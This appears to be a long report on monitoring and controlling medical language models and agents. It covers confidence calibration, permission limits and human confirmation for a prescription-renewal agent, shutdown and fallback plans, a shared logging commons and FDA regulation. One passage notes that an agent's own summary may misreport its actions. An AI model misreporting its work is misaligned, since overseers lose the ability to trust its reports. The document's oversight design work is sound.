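ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

To calculate it, they sorted the answers into groups by stated confidence. They took the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right, then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups. If a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and gets 85 right, the gap for that group is 0.10.

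Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest error, at 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude (90.4% against 88.6%) but overconfident, with an error of 0.094. GPT-4o had the highest error, at 0.127. The average error across models varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A threshold that works for dermatology questions could therefore let through too many wrong answers in other specialties.

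Confidence scores can guide referral only if they are lower when the model is wrong, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that gets 90% of answers right and assigns 90% confidence to every answer has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence can't help anyone find the wrong answers.

A study of four products on a Chinese nursing exam shows how badly this can go. *Performance of the Large Language Models* counts a confidence score of 8 or more as high. Suppose a hospital had referred every answer with a lower score:

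| Product | Wrong answers | Wrong answers referred | Right answers referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 86 | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 224 | 18 | 10 |

The rule would have caught 8% of the wrong answers. A stricter threshold would catch more of them but also refer more right answers. Boie and colleagues conclude that no single threshold suits every use. Vendors have since replaced most of these models, and the newer ones may do better.

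Another option is token probability, the probability the model assigned to its answer as it generated it. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared it with the model's stated confidence using the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and result, where lower is better. Token probability scored better for every model, though only slightly for GPT-4o (0.09 against 0.10). A hospital can use it only if the vendor provides the probabilities. It also suits a multiple-choice answer better than a two-page letter, which may contain 30 separate claims.

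Referral can also follow written rules. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Doctronic's agent must refer a case to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines, is complex or contains conflicting information, and patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician. The pilot's early results give a rough idea of how well this works. Of every 1,000 requests, the agent referred 280 and proposed to renew 720. If the published percentages apply to all of them, physicians agreed with about 193 of the referrals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for about 65 of the proposed renewals.

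By that count, the agent referred 193 of the 258 cases that needed a closer look, or 75%. The figure rises to about 90% if a case counts as missed only when neither of two physicians supported the renewal. Both figures may be too high because the physicians saw only the information the agent had collected.

### How often clinicians catch planted errors

A hospital could avoid the problem of uncertainty by having clinicians check everything. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues that tested this. Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit the replies before "sending" them.

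In a small simulation, 20 physicians reviewed draft replies, four of them faulty, and on average missed two thirds of the faulty ones. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one corrected all four. In a survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. Physicians might take more care with real patients, although they would also be busier. A hospital's logs would list all of these replies, including the uncorrected ones, as reviewed by a physician.

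Checking everything also uses up the time the model was meant to save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots clinicians had to edit nearly all AI drafts before sending them, and that measured time savings were inconsistent. Frequent edits don't prove that clinicians checked the drafts carefully, because a doctor can shorten a reply and soften its tone without noticing that the advice is wrong.

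### Controls for an agent that renews prescriptions and orders tests

A health system that builds an agent like Doctronic's and also lets it book blood tests can give the agent a separate permission for each kind of action.

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read the record of the patient who made the request | Automatic |
| Read any other patient's record | Blocked |
| Draft a renewal | Automatic |
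| Book a routine blood test | Automatic, up to a set number per patient |
| Send a renewal to the pharmacy | Only after a clinician confirms |
| Change a dose, start a drug or renew a controlled drug | Blocked |

Software outside the model should enforce these permissions. If the agent's login opens only one patient's record, the agent can't open the chart of another patient with the same name by mistake. Permissions also scale well because their number depends on the number of available actions, not on the number of tasks. For example, a single permission to send renewals covers every drug on the list and every reason a patient might need it.

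Permissions can fail when actions that are safe separately are harmful together. Booking a potassium test is harmless, but if the agent also renews the prescription that day and nobody reads the result, the patient may keep taking a drug that has become dangerous. The permission to book a test should therefore name the person who will receive the result.

**A record of each action** should contain the time, the patient, the model version, the data the agent read, the command it sent, the reply from the other software, and the name of anyone who confirmed the step. The agent's own summary can't replace this record because it may misreport the order. Utah requires monthly totals, excerpts from a random sample, and reports of any harm to patients that Doctronic becomes aware of. Those help the state follow the pilot, but finding out why the agent renewed a particular patient's prescription takes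 a full record. Keeping one requires more storage and creates more sensitive data to protect. It doesn't prevent mistakes, but it helps staff find other patients affected by the same fault.

The health system should ask for confirmation before the model takes a step that staff can't undo. Staff can cancel a booked test, but they can't reverse a dose that the patient has taken, so a prescription renewal should need confirmation before it goes out. The health system could also hold each renewal for an hour so that staff have time to stop a whole batch if they notice a fault.

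Asking a clinician to approve every step leaves very little time for each decision. If the agent handles 300 renewals a day with 12 steps each, the clinician would have to approve 3,600 steps a day.

| What the clinician approves | Approvals a day | Time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 3,600 | 10 seconds | 10 hours |
| Only the final renewal | 300 | 2 minutes | 10 hours |

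Ten seconds is enough to click "approve" but not to compare a dose with the chart. The same ten hours would allow two minutes for each renewal. Reviewers who approve one step at a time can also miss that the patient needs a different drug, because each of the 12 steps may look fine by itself.

Long runs of correct suggestions probably make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Later, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. A clinician approving 3,600 steps a day would see far more than ten correct steps in a row.

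The confirmation screen should also make the AI's output easy to check, because people defer to AI more when checking is harder, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The screen could show the drug, the dose on the old prescription, and the dates and results of the latest blood pressure reading and blood tests. It should prominently flag anything missing. A clinician could check all this in two minutes without opening the chart.

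### Switching the model off and keeping the service running

The gateway makes it easy to switch a model off, but patients will still need their prescriptions. If a clinician takes five minutes to do a renewal by hand, 300 renewals a day would take 25 hours, or about three clinicians' working days. A hospital that cut those posts when it introduced the agent may have to choose between running a faulty model and making patients wait.

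Kellogg and colleagues recommend that hospitals have a back-up plan for every critical function that relies on a language model, and decide in advance who needs to know when a model goes offline. The plan could start with a step short of a full shutdown, such as returning to the last good version or letting the agent collect information while clinicians make every decision. Another vendor's model could take over some of the work, but only if the hospital has already tested it with the same prompts and data.

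Staff also have to remember how to do the work without AI. Kellogg and colleagues propose that professionals regularly practise high-impact tasks without it, either on real work or in simulations. This takes time away from patients and gives up some of the model's benefit, so it makes most sense for tasks that can't wait, such as recognising sepsis. A hospital could also schedule a half-day shutdown of each product every few months. That would reveal missing forms, expired logins and staff who no longer know the procedure, problems that are easier to fix before an emergency.

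In Utah, either the state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time. The company's proposal lists more than 100 physicians in the state who see patients by video for $39, while Becker's Hospital Review reported that an AI renewal cost $4 at launch. If the agent stopped, patients who couldn't reach their usual doctor might have to pay nearly ten times as much for a video visit, and some who couldn't afford it might go without medicine.

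### Which safeguards scale best?

A safeguard that depends on neither the task nor the model's skill should be easy to extend to new uses. It should also keep working when the model gets worse, or becomes so fluent that people stop questioning it.

| Safeguard | Depends on | What a new task adds |
|---|---|---|
| Register and access point | Neither | One entry |
| Fixed versions and rollback | Neither | A few cases to test before each update |
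| Permissions | Neither | Nothing, unless it needs a new kind of action |
| Record of actions | Neither | More storage |
| Confirmation before irreversible steps | Neither, but it depends on the clinician's attention | More confirmations |
| Switching the model off | Neither | Nothing |
| Running the service without it | The task | A back-up plan and staff who can do the work |
| Scope limits | The task | A decision on whether to allow it |
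| Filters | The task and the filter's own skill | New tests for missed and false refusals |
| Referral on stated confidence | The model's skill | A check that the threshold still works |

The table mostly supports the claim. A hospital can add its hundredth task to the register in minutes, but may need days to write and rehearse a back-up plan for that task. Confirmation is the exception among the safeguards marked "neither", because clinicians only have time to consider a limited number of decisions properly.

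However, these safeguards ignore the content of an answer. Any control that does so has a serious gap, because it will miss an answer that is plausible and within scope but wrong. For example, a permission to send renewals covers a renewal that harms the patient as well as one that helps, and the register, version and action record would look the same in both cases.

Suppose a patient asks the agent to renew lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The patient's identity checks out, the drug is on the list and the dose matches the old label. The patient reports no side effects and says the drug is working. The agent's confidence is high, so it proposes a renewal, and a busy clinician confirms it. But the patient has dangerously high blood pressure, which often causes no symptoms. Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy magazine, quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure blood pressure and the agent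 can't.

Access to the patient's medical record might help if the record contains a recent reading. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered making such access a condition of the pilot. It weighed the advantages against the information that US clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is fair because a doctor who renews lisinopril without a recent reading can make the same mistake.

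A more direct solution is a rule that the agent can't renew lisinopril without a blood pressure reading and a kidney test from the past year. Ordinary software could enforce the rule, but writing it takes medical knowledge, and a thyroid drug would need a different test. With 192 drugs on the list, clinicians would have to write many such rules and revise them when guidelines change.

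## What would it take for institutions to monitor together?

A single hospital usually can't review enough outputs to detect a change in rare errors, but many hospitals run products built on the same few foundation models. They could combine their results to notice a bad vendor update sooner and warn each other about faults. They would first have to record errors in the same way, count how often they use each model and decide who acts on a finding. Many hospitals don't yet do this for their own models.

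### How much hospitals monitor now

Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a surveillance plan. This figure is only a rough guide to what hospitals do, because a hospital can monitor a product that came without a plan and a vendor can fail to follow the plan it wrote. The figure also covers only registered devices, so it probably leaves out many of the language models that hospitals use to draft notes and search charts.

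Hospitals' own reports are more encouraging. In a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, 65% of US hospitals reported using AI or predictive models. Of those, 61% said they had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% said they had checked for bias. But a hospital may run these checks only once, before launch.

Published studies of monitoring are scarce. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records and included 18 empirical studies in their review. The few on live monitoring came mostly from radiology departments in rich countries. The review's two studies of language models in radiology tested the models' safety before deployment, and none of the 18 was a trial of whether monitoring improves care. The review didn't systematically search regulators' databases, vendors' documents or hospitals' internal reports, so hospitals may be monitoring more than it found.

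The few live studies suggest that hospitals could learn from each other. One team tracked routing failures and users' complaints as well as accuracy, then changed its routing rules and replaced a model. Another traced variation in false alarms to the make of scanner and to flaws in the images, which any hospital with the same scanner and software would want to know. But in their separate review of reviews, El Arab and colleagues found little agreement on monitoring methods or on which results should prompt action, so two hospitals monitoring the same product may be unable to compare their findings.

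Published costs are even harder to find. Kellogg and colleagues warn of a high cost but don't estimate it. In clinicians' time alone, reviewing 300 outputs for each of ten tasks every three months would take 2,000 hours a year at ten minutes per output, or about one full-time clinician. Price notes that insurers rarely pay for this work. Poorer hospitals may be unable to afford it, and richer ones may have no financial reason to do it.

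### What a monitoring commons would share

Kellogg and colleagues propose a "monitoring commons", in which institutions log their use of language models in a standard format and share the errors they find and the repairs that worked. They would not have to share patient data or models. The proposal also includes a national database for reporting problems with language models. Nobody has yet tested the idea.

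Suppose a hospital finds that its model leaves out allergies when a chart is longer than about 100 pages. It could publish the model version, the chart length at which omissions began, the number of summaries it reviewed and the change that fixed the problem. Other hospitals using the same version could then test a few dozen of their own longest charts, and would find the fault much faster than by reviewing summaries at random.

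The logs themselves are harder to share because their prompts contain patients' information. Each hospital would probably keep its detailed logs and share only totals, such as "6 of 300 summaries left out an allergy". Hospitals would still need a standard format so that they all produce that total in the same way.

Price argues that institutions should share good results as well as failures. If one hospital's translated instructions contain far fewer mistakes than everyone else's, the others could try its prompt, which they would not find in a database of failures alone.

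### What a shared log would record

The format Kellogg and colleagues have in mind is MedLog. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) models it on syslog, a standard that computers and network equipment use to record events. Each time a model runs, software creates a record with nine fields. In the invented example below, a model drafts a discharge summary with a wrong dose.

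| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time, record number, MedLog version, links to related steps | 14 September 2026, 10:42; record 58213; step 3 of 4 |
| Model instance | The model, its version and its documentation | Summary tool 2.3, running the vendor's August 2026 snapshot |
| User identity | The software or person that made the request | Discharge software, for Dr A |
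| Target identity | The patient or insurance claim concerned | A coded patient number |
| Inputs | The prompt and data, or pointers to them | Pointers to the prompt and 42 notes |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Retrieved passages, confidence, reasoning | Six retrieved passages |
| Outputs | What the user saw | Pointer to the draft summary |
| Outcomes | What happened next | A pharmacist corrected the dose before discharge |
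| User feedback | Ratings and comments | "Should be 25 mg, not 250 mg" |
| *Proposed addition:* capability tag | The general function the task draws on | Summarization |

Kellogg and colleagues proposed the capability tag, which is not one of MedLog's nine fields. MedLog also has no field for a standard category of error, so one hospital might label this record "wrong dose, serious" and another "corrected before discharge, no harm".

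MedLog builds each record in stages. It sends the first message when the model starts, so even a run that crashes leaves a partial record. It adds the output when the model finishes, and can add the outcome days later. A hospital can install MedLog at its gateway without changing the models behind it.

Noori and colleagues estimate that logging everything would produce gigabytes to terabytes of data a day at each hospital. To save space, a hospital could store pointers instead of whole documents, or keep detailed records only after updates and for a sample of ordinary use. It should draw part of that sample at random so that it includes cases that looked routine.

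### What four pilots found

An updated version of the paper describes pilots at four institutions.

| Institution | What the model does | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University Hospital of Bern | Predicts organ failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Hospital for Tropical Diseases, Ho Chi Minh City | Predicts worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
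| UC San Diego Health | Reads charts for a report on sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| Mount Sinai Health System, New York | Predicts missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The Bern pilot found a dangerous fault that staff couldn't see at the bedside. The model's risk scores fell as a patient's latest blood test got older. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average score was 0.18 when the last test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could have taken a low score as good news when it reflected a lack of recent tests. The developers had suspected such an effect, but their evaluation left out the periods with missing measurements, when the effect is strongest.

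Staff in Bern had also complained about alarms in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already paying close attention to the patient. In the logs, about one alarm in six came in that hour. The hospital stopped sending doctors those alarms.

At Mount Sinai in New York, the logs showed that the model underestimated how many patients would miss evening appointments. It predicted 31.7%, but the actual figure was 58.5%. These appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, and an unusually large share of them were for women's health. Epic makes the model, so other health systems that use it could check their own evening clinics for the same error without Mount Sinai sending them any patient records.

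Only the San Diego pilot used a language model. The software queried the model several times with the same questions about a patient, and the answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was 100% on whether the patient was pregnant and 88.4% on whether the patient had severe sepsis. Low agreement is a useful warning that a question is hard, but agreement doesn't measure accuracy.

A finding from Bern shows why a hospital might want other hospitals' data. The model for predicting circulatory failure performed worse in women (AUC 0.81) than in men (0.87). A cumulative sum chart of this gap crossed its warning limit in February 2026 and then fell back. Noori and colleagues think the spike was probably due to small numbers, since only 64 of the 212 patients were women and the chart divided them into 18-day periods. Results from ten similar units could have shown whether that was the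 cause. But the pilots involved four different models, and each institution adapted MedLog to its own systems, so nobody has yet used it to combine results on one model from several hospitals.

### How much ten hospitals gain

Suppose ten hospitals use the same model to draft discharge summaries. Each reviews 300, and together they find mistakes in 60 of the 3,000, or 2%. These reviews provide less information than 3,000 independent ones, because summaries from the same hospital involve similar patients, templates and staff.

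Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if summaries from one hospital are no more alike than summaries from different hospitals, and 1 if each hospital's summaries are either all right or all wrong. For *m* reviews per hospital, the loss of information is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.01 = 3.99, so the 3,000 reviews give an estimate about as precise as 750 independent ones would (3,000 / 3.99). The margin of error on the 2% estimate is then about one percentage point either way, instead of half a point.

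Even a correlation of 0.01 represents large differences between hospitals. If the average error rate is 2%, hospitals' true rates have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so a hospital with a rate of 3.4% would be unremarkable. The 0.01 is an assumption, and the hospitals would have to estimate the real correlation from their own results.

Adding hospitals helps more than adding reviews. Every row below costs the same 500 hours of clinicians' time.

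| Hospitals | Reviews at each | Design effect | Equivalent independent reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 30.99 | 97 |
| 10 | 300 | 3.99 | 752 |
| 30 | 100 | 1.99 | 1,508 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.29 | 2,326 |

With this correlation, ten hospitals can get at most the equivalent of 1,000 independent reviews, however many summaries they read. That is still much better than working alone. Because any one hospital may be unusual, its 300 reviews are worth only about 75 independent ones as evidence of how the model performs elsewhere.

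Pooling is even more useful for detecting a change in error rates after a vendor's update. Each hospital can compare its own error rates before and after the update, so lasting differences between hospitals largely cancel out. If the rate of serious errors doubled from 1% to 2%, one hospital comparing 300 reviews from before the update with 300 from after would have about a 17% chance of detecting the change. Ten hospitals pooling their reviews, with 3,000 from before and 3,000 from after, would have about an 89% chance. This assumes that the update has much the same effect everywhere and that every hospital knows when it received the new version.

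Comparing hospitals also helps to locate a fault. If errors rise at all ten in the same week, the vendor's model is probably the cause. If they rise at only one, staff there should first check their own prompts, templates and retrieved documents. Each hospital still needs its own reviews, because a group with an average error rate of 2% could include a hospital with a rate of 6%.

### What device reports and drug monitoring can teach

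The FDA already collects reports of harm from medical devices in a national database called MAUDE. Its great strength is that a report can describe a problem nobody thought to look for. Its weaknesses would matter to any commons that relied on volunteers. Manufacturers file almost 97% of the reports, according to Price, and hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. Almost a third of the reports are late, most of those by more than six months, and a language model might have gone through two versions in that time.

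Reports on AI devices contain especially little information. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) studied reports filed from 2010 to 2023 and found that 98% concerned five devices. Most described the problem only as a "malfunction". Some columns in the data were empty, and the reports didn't cover risks such as unrepresentative training data.

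A low number of reports is therefore hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had any reported adverse events, a lower rate than for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices may be safer, or people may be less likely to notice and report their errors. MAUDE can't show which is true because it doesn't record how often each device was used. Twenty reports would be alarming for a tool used 1,000 times but might not be for one used 10 million times.

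For drugs, the FDA has a second system, Sentinel, that supplies the missing number. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but arrange them in a common format. The FDA sends each of them the same analysis program, and they return totals. Because the records show who took a drug, the FDA can calculate how often those patients came to harm.

The blood thinner dabigatran shows why this matters. After approving it in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding, but reports alone could not show whether bleeding was more common than with warfarin, an older drug. Sentinel's pilot system then compared new users of the two drugs and found no higher rate of bleeding with dabigatran. Doctors had probably been more likely to report bleeding because the drug was new. The comparison was crude, and a later FDA study of older patients found that dabigatran caused more bleeding in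 the stomach and bowel but less in the brain.

Sentinel's method of sending out a question and getting back only totals would suit a monitoring commons well, but its data would not. Insurance claims record that a patient received dabigatran, but not that a language model drafted the patient's discharge summary. They would also miss a dangerous omission that a nurse caught in time. Every count would need to include the model's version, because a model can change in weeks, while a drug stays the same for years.

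A commons would therefore need both free-form reports, which could reveal unexpected faults, and logs in a common format, which could show how often those faults occur.

### What stands in the way

Institutions that monitor together need a common definition of error. Stanford counts unsupported claims per summary, while another hospital might count the share of summaries with a serious error, and neither figure can be converted into the other. Even hospitals that use the same definition may apply it differently. They could check by having every hospital's reviewers grade the same 100 artificial summaries. If one team found 12 serious errors and another found 5, the hospitals would know not to compare those teams' results directly.

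Comparisons can also change what people record. Noori and colleagues warn that once people are judged on figures from the logs, they may improve the figures by narrowing what they count. The hospital with the most careful reviewers could look like the worst in the group. Publishing the number of outputs reviewed and the reviewers' scores on the shared summaries would make this easier to spot.

To monitor together, institutions would need to know how often the models are used. A hospital can count the requests that pass through its gateway. But only the vendors know how often people use consumer products for medical questions, and they may not want competitors to see those numbers.

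MedLog can record only the version name that a vendor supplies. If that name stays the same after an update, hospitals could unknowingly combine results from two different models. A commons would have more bargaining power than a single hospital in asking vendors for dated snapshots and notice of updates.

Vendors have reasons to resist sharing records, though. Noori and colleagues explain that someone with enough prompts and outputs could train an imitation of the model, reconstruct its hidden instructions or work out what was in its training data. Sharing totals instead of full records would remove most of this risk. When detailed records are shared, hospitals could sign agreements not to reverse-engineer the product.

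**Privacy.** MedLog records can contain patients' details and traces of how clinicians work, so a hospital has to protect them as carefully as the medical record. Noori and colleagues suggest federated analysis, which works much like Sentinel, and forms of encryption that let institutions calculate a joint result without seeing each other's data. But small totals can still reveal someone's identity, for example if only one patient in a town has a certain disease. The commons would have to merge or withhold such figures, which would hide some problems in small groups. Outsiders would also find it harder to check a hospital's grading if they could never read the outputs.

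Those who report errors need legal protection, because a hospital that finds 40 wrong doses has created evidence that patients' lawyers could use. In the US, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 provides some protection. It lets hospitals send safety reports in confidence to certified patient safety organisations, and generally keeps those reports out of lawsuits. It doesn't protect the original medical record, and a hospital can't assume that it covers routine AI logs.

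Clinicians may worry too, because each record can identify the person who made the request. If managers used the logs to find doctors who often override the model, doctors might stop giving honest feedback. Noori and colleagues want clinicians to be strongly represented on the bodies that govern the logs.

Experience suggests that digital records alone don't lead hospitals to share data. A 2009 US law succeeded in getting hospitals to adopt electronic records, but in 2015, according to Noori and colleagues, 96% of hospitals either claimed an exemption from reporting to specialised public health registries or did not report to them.

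Hospitals would have more reason to take part in a commons if it showed them how their error rates compare with other members'. They could also use the results to negotiate contracts that pay vendors for good performance. Kellogg and colleagues want regulators, insurers and industry to support shared monitoring. Money from vendors would be welcome, but vendors shouldn't decide which findings the commons publishes.

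**Authority to act.** Suppose ten hospitals discover that an update has doubled serious errors. Only the vendor can repair the model, and the commons can't switch it off in an eleventh hospital. Members could agree in advance on how large an increase in errors triggers a warning, and each could name someone with the power to roll back or stop the product within a day. Without such a person, a hospital could receive an accurate warning and keep using the faulty version for weeks.

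### Efforts under way

The most ambitious US proposal came from the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. Price describes its plan for a national network of assurance laboratories that would test models before release and keep monitoring them in different settings. The laboratories could give small hospitals access to expertise they can't afford. But the laboratories would still need data from those hospitals, so they would face the same obstacles with protecting privacy, tracking model versions and counting use.

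In September 2025, the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on using AI responsibly. They ask hospitals to monitor AI tools after deployment and to report safety problems confidentially. The Joint Commission's involvement could make hospitals more likely to follow the guidance, because they take accreditation seriously, but the guidance is voluntary. It also doesn't give hospitals a common log, so their reports would lack denominators, as MAUDE's do.

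Specialist registries go further in a narrower field. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares the results of imaging software with radiologists' reports from participating sites. Radiology suits this approach because radiologists already read almost every scan. When a language model writes a discharge summary, nobody routinely writes a second one for comparison, so a registry for language models would need clinicians or automated judges to grade a sample of the models' output.

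### Who would be left out

Large institutions would probably join first, because they have engineers who can install the logs and clinicians who can review outputs. All four MedLog pilots took place in major academic or specialist centres. A rural hospital could still receive warnings from the commons, but the published error rates would be based on patients at other hospitals. A low average error rate might not apply there if its charts include scanned paper notes or many of its patients speak a language that is rare elsewhere.

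Poorer countries are at greater risk of being left out. Noori and colleagues cite an August 2024 count in which only 2.3% of medical AI studies took place in low- and middle-income countries. For places with unreliable networks, they describe a minimal version of MedLog that stores records on the device and sends them when a connection returns. It needs only the header, model and output fields, which are enough to count how often people use each model version. Without the inputs or outcomes, however, it would often be impossible to tell whether an output was right.

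Patients who ask a chatbot about symptoms at home would not appear in any hospital's log, and the chatbot's developer usually doesn't learn what happened to them. If a patient later arrives at a hospital late with a serious illness, staff might connect the delay to the chatbot, but only if someone asks about it and records the answer.

A commons could bring in small hospitals at little cost by paying for a few reviews at each. Thirty reviews take about five hours. With the correlation assumed earlier, 30 reviews at a hospital new to the group add as much information as 23 independent reviews, while 30 more at a hospital that has already done 300 add the equivalent of less than two.

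## Who is responsible for monitoring under current rules?

In the United States, responsibility for monitoring depends mainly on whether a product is legally a medical device. The manufacturer of a device has to handle complaints, report serious harm and keep the product safe after release. If a product isn't a device, as is probably the case for many common uses of generalist models, nobody has those duties under device law. Monitoring then depends on what the hospital chooses to do and what its contract with the vendor requires.

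### Which products count as medical devices

Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA doesn't usually regulate administrative software or general wellness information. Congress also excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. To be excluded, the software must let the professional independently review the reasons for a recommendation. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients.

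The FDA updated its guidance on decision support in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it. The answers below are only likely, because they depend on the details of each product.

| Use | Probably a device in US law? | Main reason |
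|---|---|---|
| Scheduling appointments or billing | No | The work is administrative |
| Drafting a visit note for the doctor to check | Usually not | The software documents care |
| A general chatbot that people happen to ask about symptoms | Usually not | Its maker doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment |
| Suggesting treatments to a doctor, with sources | Not if the doctor can check the reasons independently | The decision support exclusion applies |
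| Drafting a report from a chest X-ray | Yes | The software analyses a medical image |
| Telling patients how to change their insulin dose | Yes | It guides treatment, and the exclusion covers only advice to professionals |

This test depends on what the maker intends, so it works poorly for a generalist model, whose users decide what to ask. A hospital might buy a chatbot for searching records, and a doctor might use it to choose a drug. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2024, panel members disagreed about whether the agency, the manufacturer or the health system should be responsible for generative AI. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine.

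Products outside medical device law can still harm patients. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, gives the example of software that summarises a consultation and adds a diagnosis nobody discussed. If the doctor signs the note without noticing, the next doctor may assume the diagnosis is correct.

Stanford and Duke monitor their own tools, but another hospital could use a similar product and check almost nothing. The Consumer Technology Association wrote to the FDA that few established protocols determine who should monitor generative AI tools after deployment, or how. A court might hold a hospital liable if careless use injured a patient, which is a good reason to monitor but doesn't establish how many outputs the hospital should review.

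The FDA reviews some generative products. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, with clinicians supervising. In 2026 it gave two products that draft chest X-ray reports Breakthrough status, which speeds up development and review. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this status isn't permission to sell them.

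### What manufacturers have to do now

A US device manufacturer must run a quality management system, which includes collecting feedback, handling complaints, dealing with faulty products and making improvements (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). The manufacturer must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

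These general duties don't require anyone to draw a random sample of a model's outputs and estimate its error rate. The FDA can demand extra studies for some devices, but the basic system relies heavily on people noticing problems, and clinicians often miss them.

A manufacturer usually needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A change control plan lets it make some of these changes without another application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks.

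Suppose a company sells a sepsis model and wants to retrain it every year. Its plan could say that the company will test each new version on 5,000 recent patients and release it only if it finds at least as many sepsis cases as the old version, with no more false alarms. If a version passes, the company can release it without a new review; otherwise, hospitals keep the old one. The FDA authorised the first such plans in about 2020, several years before Congress wrote them into law, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

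A company that builds on someone else's foundation model can't describe next year's update. It could specify tests that any new version must pass, but those tests would cover only the problems it had thought of. It would also need to keep using the old version if the new one failed, but the vendor might be about to retire it. A company also can't use a plan to give its device a new medical purpose, so each new purpose would need its own application.

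A plan for discrete updates also does not permit a device to learn continuously. According to Helsedirektoratet, the FDA had not approved any device that kept learning during use as of November 2024. A hospital that wanted to update a diagnostic model every week from doctors' corrections would have had no approved device to use as a precedent.

### What the FDA proposed in August 2026

The FDA's fullest attempt to apply these rules to generative AI is *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026 with 26 questions for the public. The FDA states that the paper isn't draft or final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations for future applications. The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

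The FDA suggests judging a function's risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence has four levels: giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone.

Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash would be low risk, while advice about chest pain or insulin would be high risk. Software that prescribes antibiotics without supervision for confirmed strep throat would be less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own.

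A conversation can move along the first axis, as when a patient asks what blood pressure means and, ten messages later, is told to stop taking a drug. The FDA is therefore considering realistic whole conversations as well as single answers. It thinks adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive. It also suggests that products for patients may be riskier because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer, and that sending too many people to hospital can cause harm, as can sending too few.

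The paper doesn't explain how much evidence each position on the grid would require. Covington adds that the paper doesn't link the grid to the three existing classes of medical device or settle which generative functions are devices.

**Testing before release.** The FDA is considering "competency-based" evaluation, modelled loosely on medical training. Examiners can't test a doctor on every case that might come up, so they test knowledge and judgement and then have colleagues supervise the doctor's work. A company would likewise begin with benchmarks covering up to ten elements:

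- The three safety elements cover emergencies, staying within the product's scope and admitting uncertainty.
- Four cover clinical skill: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations and communication.
- Two cover reliability, both when inputs vary and across groups of patients.
- The last covers agentic skills, such as recognising a software tool's error.

The company would test the finished product, including its prompts and filters, not just the foundation model. It would then confirm the results with more realistic evidence, such as old patient records, a silent trial, trained actors playing patients, clinicians' judgements of real cases or a prospective study. Innolitics reports that the FDA would allow a language model to act as judge if it met the same standard of independence as a human expert.

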